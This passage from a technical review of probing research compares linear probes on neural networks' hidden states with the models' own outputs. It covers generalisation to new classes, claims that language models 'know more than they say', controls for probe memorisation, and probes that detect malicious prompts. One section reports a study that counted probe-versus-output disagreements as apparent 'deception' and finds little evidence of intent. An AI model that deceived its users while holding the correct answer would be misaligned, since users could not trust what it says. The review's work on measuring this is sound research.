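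Accuracy also depends on where within a layer the classifier is attached. On the speckled photographs, a classifier using activations from inside a transformer block's feedforward part reached 63.4%, compared with 59.8% for one using the block's output, where researchers usually attach a probe. On undamaged CIFAR-10 photographs, the classifier using the block's output did better, with 92.1% compared with 85.3%.

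### Classes absent from training

A harder test uses classes that the network never learned. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which include cats and aeroplanes. They froze each network and trained a linear probe on CIFAR-100, whose classes include apples and castles. They define generalisation as the probe's accuracy on new images of these classes. The network has no outputs for these classes, so by this definition it can generalise well even though it cannot classify the images without the probe. The definition is useful for choosing a network to reuse, but it measures the network and the probe together.

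Networks with nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 could differ greatly on this test. The aim was to predict the differences using only CIFAR-10 images. The main measure, effective dimension, treats the hidden states of one class as a cloud of points and estimates in how many directions the cloud spreads. A simpler measure, the participation ratio, gives the idea. If the variances along the cloud's main directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the ratio is

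(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The participation ratio is 4 for four equal variances and about 1.06 for variances of 1, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, because nearly all the spread in the second case lies in one direction. Effective dimension gives more weight to the points that matter most for placing a boundary between classes.

It is also one ingredient of the critical dimension, N, which researchers used to follow hidden states during grokking:

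N = P·D / (Ψ·(1 + 1/R²)).

P is the number of classes, and D and R are the clouds' effective dimension and radius. The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1 and is small when a network shrinks its clouds almost to points. With P = 2, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, reducing D from 10 to 5 lowers N from about 11 to 5.6, which makes the original classes easier to separate.

Yet the networks with a lower effective dimension did worse on new classes. Chou and colleagues think these networks had specialised too much. For example, a network that gives all cats nearly the same hidden state may have kept few of the features needed to tell a lion from a leopard.

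Chou and colleagues report correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 between effective dimension and the probe's accuracy on new classes within each of five network designs. The correlations for accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.12 to 0.76. Networks of the same design differed in training settings such as the learning rate and weight decay, which could affect both the dimension and the probe's accuracy. The correlations therefore don't show that increasing a network's effective dimension would improve the probe's accuracy.

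Chou and colleagues then looked at 20 standard ImageNet designs, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet. In one case, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7%, but the accuracy of a linear probe for car models fell from 54.0% to 40.5%. Effective dimension also fell, from 11.4 to 9.2.

For each of the 14 designs in the paper's main results, the researchers picked whichever of two sets of weights had the higher dimension and utility, then tested both sets on nine other datasets. The pick was right in 92 of the 126 comparisons, or 73%. The paper gives 37% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy, but that figure appears to cover all 20 designs. In the same 126 comparisons, choosing by accuracy was right only 40 times, or 32%, so dimension and utility were still the better guide. Their advantage comes from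 the convolutional networks, however. For the two largest vision transformers, they were right in only 5 of 18 comparisons.

Effective dimension is useful only for comparing trained networks of similar accuracy, because untrained networks have a very high effective dimension and generalise badly. When the shifted images were damaged images from the original classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network instead of fitting a probe, the older and newer weights performed about equally well.

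Researchers can also test how well a network's features separate new classes without training a probe on those classes. *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization* (Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker, 2024) fine-tuned six pretrained networks on 15 classes and examined how well five other classes separated at each layer. The two datasets were CIFAR-100 photographs, with five kinds of flower as the new classes, and Chinese calligraphy, where the task was to identify the artist.

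The main readout used K-means, a procedure that sorts points into clusters without seeing any labels. The researchers scored the agreement between the clusters and the true classes from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). They also trained a linear probe on 500 labelled examples of the new classes. These are some of the results, using each network's best layer for the new classes:

| Network and images | Accuracy on the 15 training classes | Clustering score, new classes | Linear probe accuracy, new classes |
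|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, photographs | 97% | 0.26 | 90% |
| Swin, photographs | 95% | 0.04 | 67% |
| ViT, calligraphy | 98% | 0.68 | 97% |
| Swin, calligraphy | 99% | 0.59 | 93% |

ViT and Swin, both vision transformers, were about equally accurate on the classes they were trained on, but ViT separated the new classes much better on photographs. The best layer depended mainly on the model's design. It was in the first third of ViT and at the end of Swin, and it was usually the same for photographs and calligraphy. This is consistent with the finding that fine-tuning makes the last layer best, because that finding concerned classes included in the fine-tuning.

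The two readouts usually agreed on which layer was best, but they suggest very different levels of performance on the flowers. ViT's hidden states hardly group the flowers by species (a clustering score of 0.26), while a probe trained on 100 labelled examples per species identifies nine in ten correctly. The scales aren't directly comparable, but the contrast shows how much the labels add. The clustering also used label information, because the researchers gave K-means the number of classes and used the true labels to pick the layer.

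## Hidden states compared with a language model's own probabilities

When a language model answers a question wrongly and a probe on its hidden states gets it right, researchers often say that the model knows more than it says. The studies behind this claim use two kinds of question. The first kind asks for a fact, such as which company makes a certain bus. The fact probably appeared in the training data, so a right answer shows recall, and a successful probe suggests that the weights store the fact. The second kind asks whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. If the argument is new, the model can't recall the answer and has to apply what it has learned to an unseen input. Hidden states and output can disagree on both kinds of question, but only questions about new arguments clearly test generalisation.

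### Disagreement without lying

Several early papers compared such disagreements to lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues looked for other explanations in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023). They tested two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on three datasets in which each item has two possible answers. BoolQ contains yes–no questions based on web searches, SciQ has science exam questions (reduced to one right and one wrong option), and CREAK has true and false statements.

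They read each model in two ways. For a query, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers. For the probe, they had the model read a question followed by an answer, then trained a linear classifier on the final hidden state to label the pair correct or incorrect. They also tried a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities. These are the accuracies:

| Questions | Model | Query | Probe | Weighted average |
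|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT-2 XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-2 XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT-2 XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

To explain the probe's advantage, Liu and colleagues looked at how confident each method was. In cases of *confabulation*, the query is confidently wrong while the probe is unsure. For example, the query might give the correct answer a probability of 0.10 and the probe 0.55, so the probe is counted as correct mainly because it is less overconfident. In cases of *heterogeneity*, the two methods do well on different questions, and the probe is more accurate overall if it does well on more of them. In cases of "deception", the probe is confidently right and the query confidently wrong, for example 0.90 against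 0.10. Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks because they don't claim that the models intend to mislead anyone.

Most disagreements were cases of confabulation or heterogeneity. Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and it also produced many errors by the probe.

The queries also did no better than guessing on CREAK, which suggests that the cause is a bias towards "true" rather than deception. If a model gives "true" a high probability whatever the statement, it will be confidently wrong about every false one. Any false statement that the probe confidently classifies as false will then count as "deception", even though the model's only fault is a misplaced threshold. Liu and colleagues didn't report whether the queries ranked true statements above false ones, which would settle whether this explanation is right. They do say that a better prompt would probably change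 the results, especially on CREAK.

The probe also had the advantage of training on many labelled examples, while the queries used none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question–answer pairs, its answers became more accurate than the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe was still more accurate by 1.7 points on BoolQ.

The weighted average beat the probe in four of the six cases. Liu and colleagues infer that the hidden states hold some information in a form that a linear probe can't read. A simpler explanation is that the two methods read different states. The query depends on the state after the question, and the probe reads the state after both the question and a proposed answer.

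### Hidden knowledge of facts

The phrase "knows more than it says" needs a definition before anyone can test it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by how well a score separates correct answers from plausible wrong ones. Take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question. Then

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

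K resembles AUC but compares only answers to the same question. Adding a constant to every score for a question leaves K unchanged, so a threshold offset can't lower it.

A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some score that uses its inner layers gives a higher average K than every score that uses only its output probabilities. The difference must also be too large to be due to chance.

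Gekhman and colleagues tested three output scores: the probability of the answer string, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). For P(True), they showed the model a question and an answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and took the probability of "True". Their inner score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it had read the question and the answer.

The researchers used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing, as it was for 64% of questions. Another language model graded the answers. The people and things in the probe's training questions did not appear in the test questions, so the probe couldn't have learned the test answers from its training labels.

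One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B and the probe gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | String probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
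| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

On this question, the probe ranks five more pairs correctly than the string probability does, but only three more than P(True). K does not measure confidence. The probe's K is perfect, but its highest score is 0.465, so the usual cutoff of 0.5 would reject every answer, including the two correct ones.

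The probe had a higher average K than all three output scores for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best output score's. This gap would be 40% if, for example, the probe put 70% of pairs in the right order and the best output score put 50%. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral 7B and only 14% for Llama 3 8B. In a smaller test with 200 sampled answers per question, it was 12.5% for Qwen3-32B.

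P(True) was the best output score in every case, which is why Llama's gap is so small. The gap would have been considerably larger if measured against either string probability. Llama could often identify a correct answer that it was unlikely to generate.

The definition requires a comparison with every output score, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three. They call their results a lower bound because a better probe might find more knowledge in the hidden states. But a better output score would shrink the gap, so the 40% gap isn't a lower bound on hidden knowledge. None of the three output scores was fitted to the labels used to train the probe. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on those labels to combine all three scores would be fairer.

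For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the added correct answer above every wrong one, although that answer appeared in none of the model's 1,000 samples. The model may still produce it extremely rarely, since 1,000 samples can easily miss a very improbable answer. The probe is less likely to have simply favored answers that the model seldom writes, because all the correct answers in its training data were the model's first choices.

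These cases resemble the multiple-choice results on the reversal curse, where models could pick out a name that they could hardly ever produce. In both, the model is given the correct answer and only has to recognise it. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% for the model's first choice to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% when they chose by string probability. When they added the correct answer to the candidates, the probe chose correctly 32.0% of the time. Their comparison doesn't include P(True), the strongest of the output scores, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement required hidden states.

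### Judging new arguments

Villuri and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. They wrote out 30 patterns of argument on 20 topics each, which gave 600 sets of premises, each with a valid conclusion. For each set they also made an invalid conclusion by changing one thing, usually by adding or removing a negation. To test a probe or fitted threshold, they trained it on 29 patterns, tested it on all 20 versions of the remaining one, and repeated this for every pattern.

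The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, is the one that answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions. The table compares it with two larger models from the same family:

| Readout | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| More probable of "yes" and "no", accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin with one fitted threshold, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
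| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe on the smallest model classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly, almost 40 points more than the model's answers. A single fitted threshold recovers 31 of those points without using the hidden states. Comparing the probe only with the answers would therefore have overestimated the value of using the hidden states by more than a factor of four.

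The correction hardly needs labels. Villuri and colleagues got the same 81.0% accuracy by subtracting the median margin from every margin, which makes half of the answers "yes" and requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid. Four worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. They moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above the switching point to almost exactly on it, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUC of the margin barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mostly corrected the model's bias towards "yes" and did little to improve its judgement of the arguments.

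But a threshold fitted to one wording of the question worked less well for another. Villuri and colleagues also varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), but the ranking changed much less.

A different fault makes the 8B model seem worse than the 4B model when it answers freely. The 8B model wrote neither "yes" nor "no" in 113 of its 1,200 replies. Its margins were at least as good as the 4B model's, so the drop isn't evidence that it is worse at judging arguments.

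The probe's AUC exceeds the margin's by 0.076 at 0.6B but by only 0.008 at 8B, where the 95% confidence interval is about 0.000 to 0.019. Part of this shrinkage is a ceiling effect, because the margin's AUC at 8B is already 0.980. In the smallest model, the margin puts 11.3% of valid–invalid pairs in the wrong order and the probe 3.6%. In the largest, the figures are 2.0% and 1.1%. The probe thus cuts these errors by nearly half at 8B, though the confidence interval is also compatible with almost no reduction.

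The probe also made errors that the model did not. The 4B model got 82 conclusions wrong, and the probe was right on 52 of these (63.4%). The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, or 60 errors, so it must have made about 30 errors on conclusions that the model judged correctly. This resembles the heterogeneity that Liu and colleagues described.

Some of the probe's success has nothing to do with logic, because a conclusion can sound implausible whatever the premises, especially if someone has simply inserted a "not". When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the input, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. Including the premises made a much larger difference for invalid conclusions that keep the same words but swap the roles of two things, raising the AUC from 0.592 to 0.915. This is better evidence that the model's hidden states reflect whether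 the argument is valid.

### Mazes and arbitrary letters

A second task used conclusions that cannot be judged by how they sound. The prompt describes an ant that starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up. The model must say whether the ant ends at a given position. Every wrong position is the true endpoint of another route with the same number of moves, so right and wrong positions look alike. A probe given only the position scored 0.500.

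The 0.6B model again answered "yes" every time. On routes of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both only slightly better than chance. On routes of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

The results on short routes complicate the claim that a bad threshold accounts for most hidden knowledge. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the output probabilities' AUC of 0.587 allows at most about 56% accuracy at any threshold, and the probe's AUC of 0.704 allows about 65%. Correcting the threshold would therefore recover less than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. The probe's lead of 0.118 in AUC is also larger than any it has on the logic task. Output probabilities may be a good substitute for hidden states mainly when the model can do the task well.

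The remaining 30 combinations of wording and labels used arbitrary letters. In one version, the model had to answer "B" if the premises supported the conclusion and "A" if they did not. The 4B model's margin ranked the conclusions in reverse in this version, so a probe would look far better than the output although both contain nearly the same information.

Bias towards one answer also affects much stronger models. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked models about the order of people in freshly generated lines of 4 to 1,024. GPT-4.1 was 93.1% accurate when the premises used "in front of" and "behind", but only 70.9% when the same problems used "left" and "right". With "left" and "right", it answered "yes" to 78% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for half. The answers alone don't show whether GPT-4.1's margins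 still ranked the questions well.

In other cases, the model may have no hidden knowledge of the correct answer. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) examined models that judge whether a piece of reasoning is valid. A correct final answer sometimes led them to accept faulty reasoning. On these cases, even a probe trained on labelled examples from all groups stayed near chance. A probe trained on the cases that the models judged correctly also began near 50%, but it moved towards the wrong verdict as the models wrote out their evaluation, and passed 80% just before they gave it. Neither probe reliably recovered the correct verdict, although a linear probe can't rule out that it was present in a more complicated form.

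### How the output baseline changes the gap

Each way of reading a language model's output has its own faults. A written answer doesn't show how the model ranked the possible answers, a string's probability depends on its length and wording, and a question posed in words also tests whether the model can follow the question. The gap between a probe's results and those of any one of these methods therefore partly reflects the method's faults, and a better method narrows the gap without any change in the hidden states.

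The largest gaps come from comparisons with the model's written or chosen answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 80 yes–no questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. Across the models, probes recovered the answer that followed from the premises at least 96.9% of the time, while the models themselves chose it 35–52.5% of the time. The model has to reason from new premises, so the task is closer to generalisation than to recall.

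Ding and Zhang argue that the models weren't repeating one answer, because "yes" was correct for 47.5% of the questions. But always answering "yes" would score 47.5%, exactly what their DeepSeek model scored, and always answering "no" would score 52.5%. Both scores are within the range they observed. Constant answers can't explain scores as low as 35%. Without the AUC of the margins, it is unclear how much of the gap would remain after fitting a threshold.

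Ding and Zhang also passed hidden states from the middle of the network through the model's own final layer and found accuracies of only 50–58%. They conclude that the model doesn't yet treat the information as an answer at that depth. This test again counts only which word scores higher, so an offset toward one word could lower accuracy even if the scores rank the examples well.

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, fitted linear regressions to hidden states to estimate statistics such as a county's unemployment rate or a company's total assets. The regressions were more accurate than the numbers the models wrote. An earlier version of the paper reports this for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, often with only a few dozen labelled examples. Those examples may explain part of the regressions' advantage, because they could also be used to correct the written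 numbers. For instance, if a model puts every unemployment rate two points too high, a few labels are enough to find the error and subtract it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the regressions were sometimes more accurate than the written numbers on a statistic for which they had no labels.

Results on the same test can also differ widely between studies that use different baselines. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates correct answers from wrong ones. They gave a model each question with one possible answer at a time. To find the direction, they used 50 labelled questions and subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for correct answers. They then scored new answers by how far their hidden states lay along this direction.

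In tests on five models, the direction was more accurate than the string probability of each option, by up to 32 percentage points on two tests of knowledge, ARC-Challenge and MMLU. With Gemma 2 2B on ARC-Challenge, for example, accuracy was 66.5% using the direction and 44.4% using string probability. The lead was larger, at 38 to 52 points, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

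String probability is a weak baseline for choosing between options because it depends on how each option is worded and scores each one without the others in the prompt. An ordinary multiple-choice prompt lists all the options, so the model can compare them before it answers.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, used this stronger baseline. They compared linear probes with the options that two models chose. The table gives each model's accuracy, followed by the probe's advantage in percentage points:

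| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 90.9% (+0.0) | 85.0% (+0.2) |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 65.2% (+0.2) | 54.7% (+0.2) |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 47.8% (+2.5) | 32.6% (+4.1) |
| BBH, algorithmic problems | 51.0% (+4.4) | 45.1% (+5.5) |
| TruthfulQA, misconceptions | 58.8% (+21.3) | 56.7% (+19.6) |
| BBQ, stereotypes about age | 83.2% (+9.3) | 59.9% (+29.3) |

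On ARC-Challenge, hidden states looked much better than string probability in one study, but in the other they have essentially no advantage over the option the model chooses. The two studies read the hidden states in different ways, so the change of baseline may not explain the whole contrast. The arithmetic and algorithmic problems are closer to generalisation, and on them the probes lead by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Some of that lead might also disappear if the same labels were used to correct the model's preference for certain options.

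For the large gap on BBQ, an obvious correction of this kind is a fixed bonus for the option that the text doesn't say. This option is right for about half of the questions, but Llama chose it for only 13–27%, while the probes chose it for 38–51%. Park, Pyun and Jo suggest that the models tend to give a definite answer even when they should abstain. A probe trained on labelled BBQ questions can learn how often the option is right, so the bonus might close much of the gap.

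The TruthfulQA result is harder to explain away, because the hidden states did better in both studies. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction learned from ARC-Challenge did not work on TruthfulQA. In two of the three small models, the directions for the two tests were nearly perpendicular. If the hidden states had a single signal for truth, one direction should have worked on both tests. The TruthfulQA probes may have found knowledge that doesn't appear in the models' outputs, or they may have learned from their labels what kind of answer is marked correct on this test.

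### What hidden states add to a strong baseline

The most demanding comparison tests whether hidden states still help when a classifier already makes extensive use of the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a model's answer was wrong. It used the prompt, the answer, the answer's length, format and wording, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers. They then added a linear probe's score and measured the rise in AUC. Both classifiers learned from the same labels, which removes the training advantage that probes have in most other studies.

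They tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two tasks about computer security. In one, the model had to recall the catalogue code for a type of attack or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a code that doesn't exist. The other used multiple-choice questions. Adding the hidden states raised the AUC by these amounts:

| Task | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling codes | +0.0016 | +0.0040 |
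| Multiple choice | +0.0289 | +0.0596 |

All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero. When Li and colleagues gave the multiple-choice baseline the model's full reply as well as the text of the chosen option, the gain for Llama fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.052). Changing one part of a strong baseline thus removed about a third of the gain that had seemed to come from the hidden states.

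The probe alone detected invented codes better than wrong choices, but it improved on the baseline far less for codes. A high score for a probe is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to a baseline. For Qwen, a classifier that saw only the code already reached an AUC of 0.983, which left almost no room for the probe to improve the result. This classifier could memorise which codes exist, because the same code could appear in both the training and the test answers.

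This makes the baseline very strong for catching errors but less suitable for measuring what the model knows, because the knowledge that a code is real came from the researchers' labels, not from the model's probabilities. A small gain over such a baseline means that hidden states add little for someone who already has those labels, but they could still contain much more than the model's own output does. The gains on multiple-choice questions are harder to attribute to the labels, because each question appeared only once, so none was in both the training and the test data.

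## Tests of whether a probe can be trusted

A probe is a trained model, and researchers judge it by its score on inputs it hasn't seen, so it can fail in the same ways as the networks it is supposed to explain. For example, it may memorise its labels or rely on a cue that stops working when the data change.

### Random labels as a control

Suppose a probe on a language model's hidden states identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy. The hidden states may distinguish nouns from verbs, or they may only identify each word, and the probe may have learned from its training labels that "dog" is a noun.

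*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a test for whether a probe has memorised the answers. In a control task, each word in the vocabulary is given a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always be tagged as an adverb and "ran" as a number. The language model can't have learned these tags from text, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

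These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 possible tags:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scores only a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real tags but is far better at memorising, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. A probe with low selectivity could have memorised the real tags, but low selectivity doesn't prove that it did.

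Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that it is easier to tell which word is present from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

Pimentel and colleagues object that a control task is a different kind of problem from real tagging. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's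 other tests suggested otherwise. Accuracy on random tags depends on the hidden state as well as the probe, because a probe can look up a word's tag only if the hidden state encodes which word it is.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If one probe reaches 97% accuracy with a simple rule and another does so by memorising thousands of words, the second needs more bits. According to the paper, this measure, unlike selectivity, doesn't require researchers to tune the probe's size.

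A control task is most useful when its labels preserve the shortcut researchers are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. For example, if two positions have equal numbers of states, and 80% of the states work at one position and 20% at the other, position alone gives an AUC of 0.80.

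The paper therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained a second set of probes on them. These control probes could still use position but nothing else. The real probes beat them in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Shuffling all the labels together would also have removed the link between labels and position, so the control would have missed the shortcut.

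*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* gives another example, from models that process both images and text. This 2026 paper trained probes to predict the colour of "node A" in a diagram from the hidden states for small patches of the image. On patches that contained a coloured node, the probes scored 100% by outputting the patch's own colour, without identifying whether the node was A. The paper fixed this by adding diagrams with no node A to the training data, labelled "not applicable".

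### Information in the question and the answer

A probe can pass a control task and still measure something other than the model's own knowledge. For example, a probe that predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly may only have learned to recognise hard questions, which all models tend to get wrong.

Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by training probes on another model's hidden states. They gave factual and mathematical questions to three models of similar size, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. One probe used Llama's hidden states to predict whether Llama would answer correctly, and another used Gemma's to make the same prediction. If Llama's states contain information about whether it will answer correctly that Gemma's lack, the first probe should do better.

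On the full test sets, the other models' states were generally as useful as a model's own. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a sign that Gemma will succeed is usually a sign that Llama will too. This overlap could hide any private information. Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these factual questions, a model's own states gave predictions about 5% better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On the mathematical questions, they gave no advantage.

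Exactly one of the two models answers each selected question correctly, which puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. Any sign in Gemma's states that Gemma will succeed leads to the wrong prediction for Llama. The 5% may therefore exaggerate how much a model's own states add. The result for mathematics is more convincing because a model's own states had no advantage there, even though the selection favoured them.

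A probe's target can also be predictable from the visible answer. In a second experiment, Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging ones they were given. They compared hidden-state probes with a classifier that used ten features of the written answer, including its length, format and completeness. For the 4B model, the ten features predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947 and the hidden states with 0.818. With a more lenient definition of correctness, the figures were 0.970 and 0.837. Using both together didn't help.

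The ten features did well because these models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot without looking inside the model. Even something as simple as the answer's length may be hard to recover with a linear probe on one hidden state, so the probe can perform worse than the ten features even if the model contains more information. Villuri and colleagues conclude only that this kind of experiment can't show that the hidden states add anything, not that they were uninformative.

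The labels caused a further problem. The researchers first marked answers by searching for keywords, which counted 15.7% as correct. When two strong language models judged the answers strictly, the figure fell to 5.5%. The keyword labels depended partly on wording, so a probe could predict them from any hidden state that reflected the wording. The probes therefore appeared to succeed even on new kinds of argument. Testing on new inputs doesn't reveal this error if the labels there also contain it.

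In computer security tests, Li and colleagues found that hidden states only slightly improved a baseline that combined all five kinds of information visible from outside the model. Gains this small are hard to interpret, because a classifier that combines the five kinds can do slightly worse than the best one alone, and hidden states might only make up for that loss. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a loss of up to 0.02, so they also checked whether each gain clearly exceeded 0.02. Only Llama's multiple-choice gain did, although in every setting the baseline with hidden states added did better than any of the five kinds alone.

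*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) also compared its probes with the strongest baseline the researchers could find. They had set a minimum lead of 0.05 in AUC. A classifier that used an 8B model's internal activity to separate two types of failure beat the baseline by 0.055, but for a 4B model the lead was 0.049. A different probe, meant to find the step at which the 4B model's reasoning failed, did not beat a simple rule based on the length of the reasoning in any of ten runs.

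### Probes on new datasets

Many probes that score very well on held-out inputs fail on a different dataset. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a language model's answers were. They tested each type of probe on its own dataset and under four kinds of distribution shift.

To score a probe, they discarded the answers it rated least reliable, a few at a time, and measured the quality of those that remained. A score of 1 means that the probe discards answers in the best possible order, and 0 means that it does no better than discarding them at random. The baseline was the probability that the model gave to its own answer, which needs no training and so can't suffer from a change of training data. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B on three datasets with short answers:

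| Training data | Probe on a middle layer | Probe on the last layer | Output probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe was slightly better than output probability on familiar data and clearly worse on all other data. Only one of the eleven methods beat output probability under any shift. It scored 0.59 under the mildest shift on Llama, and it includes output probability as a component. No method beat output probability under any shift on Gemma 2 9B.

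However, output probability failed on datasets with long answers, where it scored −0.01 even without a shift. The middle-layer probe scored 0.32 on the dataset it was trained on and at most 0.12 on others, so no method worked well under a shift. The results also depended on the grading method, and the middle-layer probe held up better when a language model graded the answers.

Scores on familiar data poorly predicted these failures. Two versions of an attention-based probe scored 0.63 on short answers from their own dataset. Under the last shift in the table, one scored 0.08 and the other −0.36, which is far worse than discarding answers at random.

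Stacey and colleagues then trained new linear probes on each dataset separately, and these still did well. The hidden states still contained the information, but its relationship to the answers' quality had changed. A probe's failure under a shift therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

Another way to test a probe is to leave out each dataset in turn, train the probe on the others, and test it on the one left out. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with probes that detect malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset left out of training. This means that the share of malicious–benign pairs in which the probe scored the benign prompt higher rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the drop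 in AUC ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts. A probe can classify these just by recognising where a prompt comes from, and a separate classifier could identify the source 96.6% of the time. Recognising the source can't fully explain the gap, which was still 12.5 percentage points on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

Fomin also measured how far each feature's usefulness depended on a particular dataset. Let w be the weight the classifier gives a feature when it trains on all the datasets, and wᵢ the weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

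r = the smallest value of wᵢ / w.

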